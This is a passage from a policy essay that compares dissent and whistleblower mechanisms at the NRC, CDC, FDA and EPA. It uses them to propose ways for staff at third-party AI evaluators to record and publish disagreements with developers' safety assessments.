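Little evidence exists on how well the procedures work. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use them about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. That could mean most disputes end informally, as the agency wants, or that people are afraid to file. The agency took the second possibility seriously enough to commission a study of reprisals, finished in 2018, which it cites among its reasons for revising both directives.

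Successful dissent is also hard to see from outside. If managers change a draft and the dissenter then agrees to it, nothing in the published document shows that she objected. The visible cases are therefore mostly those where she failed to persuade anyone.

In March 2026 the NRC set shorter targets for handling staff dissent. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 days to between 11 and 21. Staff now screen each filing for its importance to safety before deciding how much work to put into it. Mike King, the agency's top manager, said that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody wanted to spend years on them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended matching the response to the safety significance of the issue.

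A faster process is reasonable, and the old pace would be useless for AI because 59 business days is nearly 12 weeks, longer than METR spent inside Anthropic. Two trial runs of the faster non-concurrence process took 7.5 days on average. But panels used to have 75 days for the report alone, and they will struggle to be as thorough when the whole case has to end within 21 days, even if the people assigned to it do nothing else, as the NRC plans. Someone also has to judge how important an objection is before anyone has examined it fully.

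Even unpublished dissents can be useful later. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, including its radiation exposure limits, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency by letter to hand over non-concurrences. Senators could ask for them by name because the agency has to keep the forms.

### Twelve years without a complaint

Other agencies had no such forms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the CDC, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the office that prepares for public health emergencies. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) found that none of the four had procedures that defined political interference or explained how to report it. According to NTD's *CDC, FDA Workers Observed Incidents of Political Interference*, GAO learned that the agencies had identified no formal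 internal complaints about it from 2010 through 2021.

That period includes the summer of 2020, when Paul Alexander tried to stop the CDC's weekly reports until he could review them. When GAO interviewed employees and opened a confidential hotline for two months, some said they had seen what looked like political interference. They had not reported it because they feared retaliation, didn't know how to, or assumed that their leaders already knew. People who call a hotline aren't a representative sample, and GAO called the interference only "potential". Still, the lack of complaints didn't show that staff had no concerns, and the same caution applies when an AI evaluator reports no internal dissent.

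GAO made seven recommendations, including that the agencies write procedures for reporting interference. Such procedures would help employees who don't know where to report it, but would do less for those who expect their managers to punish them.

### The EPA's chemical assessments

In 2021, several scientists who reviewed new chemicals at the EPA alleged that managers were weakening their assessments. Truthout, republishing a ProPublica report, describes how managers encouraged them to delete evidence of harms such as cancer and miscarriage. The scientists said that managers sometimes deleted the evidence themselves. Companies can't sell a new chemical until the EPA has reviewed it, so they want quick and favourable answers, much as AI developers do before a launch.

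Five scientists took complaints to EPA's inspector general, whose office is part of the agency but reaches its findings independently of agency managers. In September 2024 the office published five reports, including EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024). E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* reports that investigators confirmed retaliation against three of the five for expressing differing scientific opinions, which broke EPA's scientific integrity policy. In one of the three cases, managers also violated the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. Managers had called the scientists "too conservative" about risk.

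Managers punished the scientists by giving them lower performance ratings, passing them over for promotion and moving them to other jobs, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. PEER, which represented the scientists, reports in *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) that managers also withheld awards. Each decision can look routine on its own, which helps explain why the investigation took about three years.

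The reports vindicated three scientists but did not restore any of the deleted sentences. They covered how managers had treated the scientists and did not address whether the evidence belonged in the assessments. Readers could learn that someone had punished the people who worried about a particular chemical, but not whether the chemical was safe.

Outside authorities can lose their independence too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed EPA's inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

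### What the law protects in AI

Staff at an AI evaluator have less to rely on than EPA staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act relies on the general whistleblower directive of 2019. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law.

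| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | A third-party evaluator's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 | Apparently not covered |
| EU directive, with the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Probably covered |
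| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | AI companies' workers | Serious dangers and breaches of federal law | Possibly not covered |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees, including CAISI's | Lawbreaking and serious dangers, including those caused by censoring research | Not covered |

Under SB 53, a developer's employees can go to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But staff at an outside evaluator such as METR aren't the developer's employees. The law bars a developer from using a contract to silence its own safety employees, but it doesn't appear to bar a contract that silences an outside evaluator.

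Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, rate the federal bill highly but find a similar gap. The bill could leave out evaluators whom developers contract to test their models, who are among the people best placed to notice a problem. The larger draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also includes whistleblower protections. Tech Policy Press argues that Congress shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, because lawmakers already know how AI companies can keep insiders quiet.

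European law gives the strongest protection against confidentiality agreements. Nobody can sign away their rights under the directive, and a person who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking a promise of secrecy. They normally have to report to an authority first and can go public if it doesn't act in time, or immediately if the danger is imminent. An evaluator in California might find these rights hard to use against an American developer.

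American trade secrets law offers narrower protection. It lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't protect someone who gives the same information to a newspaper.

A larger limit of all these laws is that they mostly deal with lawbreaking or serious danger, and editing a report is usually neither. If the developer persuades the evaluator to replace "inadequate" with "room to strengthen", it has probably broken no law, so the tester who objects may have nothing she is entitled to report. SB 53 comes closest to covering her complaint, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could apply if the developer itself advertised the safeguard as effective, but hardly to softer wording in someone else's report.

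### Leaving OpenAI's economics team

People leave when no dissent channel seems worth using. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, such as job losses. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the report's opening, in which the sources said the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the company's economic research team.

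One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and, Gizmodo reports, joined METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in his farewell message to colleagues of a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. In an internal memo quoted by *WIRED*, an executive wrote that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world, it was also expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. A company may reasonably want its researchers to work on solutions, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI held back results. The public learned from the departures that at least two researchers were unhappy, but not which findings, if any, OpenAI had refused to publish.

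Rick Piltz's resignation had more effect on the climate plan because he provided the edited drafts. An AI researcher who did the same would risk a lawsuit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told senators that he had resigned partly to speak more freely about the industry (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). When he left in 2024, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. He refused. The company dropped the demand after journalists exposed it, but ordinary confidentiality duties remained.

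### Making dissent work in a small field

A dissent in an evaluator's report would normally go through the same publication review as the rest of the report, and a developer with broad redaction rights could remove most of an argument about hidden evidence. The contract could bar the developer from changing or removing one line, such as "one of the five testers thinks the evidence supports a less favourable conclusion about the safeguard". That line reveals no method or trade secret. The full objection could go to a regulator with a duty of secrecy.

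Anonymity will rarely protect evaluators who dissent, because their teams are so small. If only three people have read a redacted passage, an unsigned memo about it has three possible authors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't accept anonymous filings under its dissent procedure. An employee can ask a manager to file on her behalf, but the agency warns that it may not be able to protect her identity.

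Making disagreement routine may be better. Before seeing the final draft, every member of the team could record their own answers to the main questions, and the evaluator could publish the spread of answers. Nobody would then have to single themselves out to dissent. This wouldn't help the developer's own employees, who need a private way to raise disagreements, such as the interviews METR held with Anthropic staff.

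Published dissent can also be misused. Philip Cooney used a paper funded by his former employer to make settled climate findings look doubtful, and a developer could similarly quote the one tester who thought its safeguard was fine. Readers who see two statements of equal length may assume that expert opinion is evenly split. Stating how many experts hold each view helps, and so does printing the majority's reasons for disagreeing, as the NRC does on its forms.

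A lone dissenting tester may still be right. If the developer has removed the evidence, readers can't check, but they know which finding to ask about. Liam Byrne's committee had to ask Anthropic for METR's full assessment. If the committee had had a note of where METR's team disagreed, it could have started with the most important passages.
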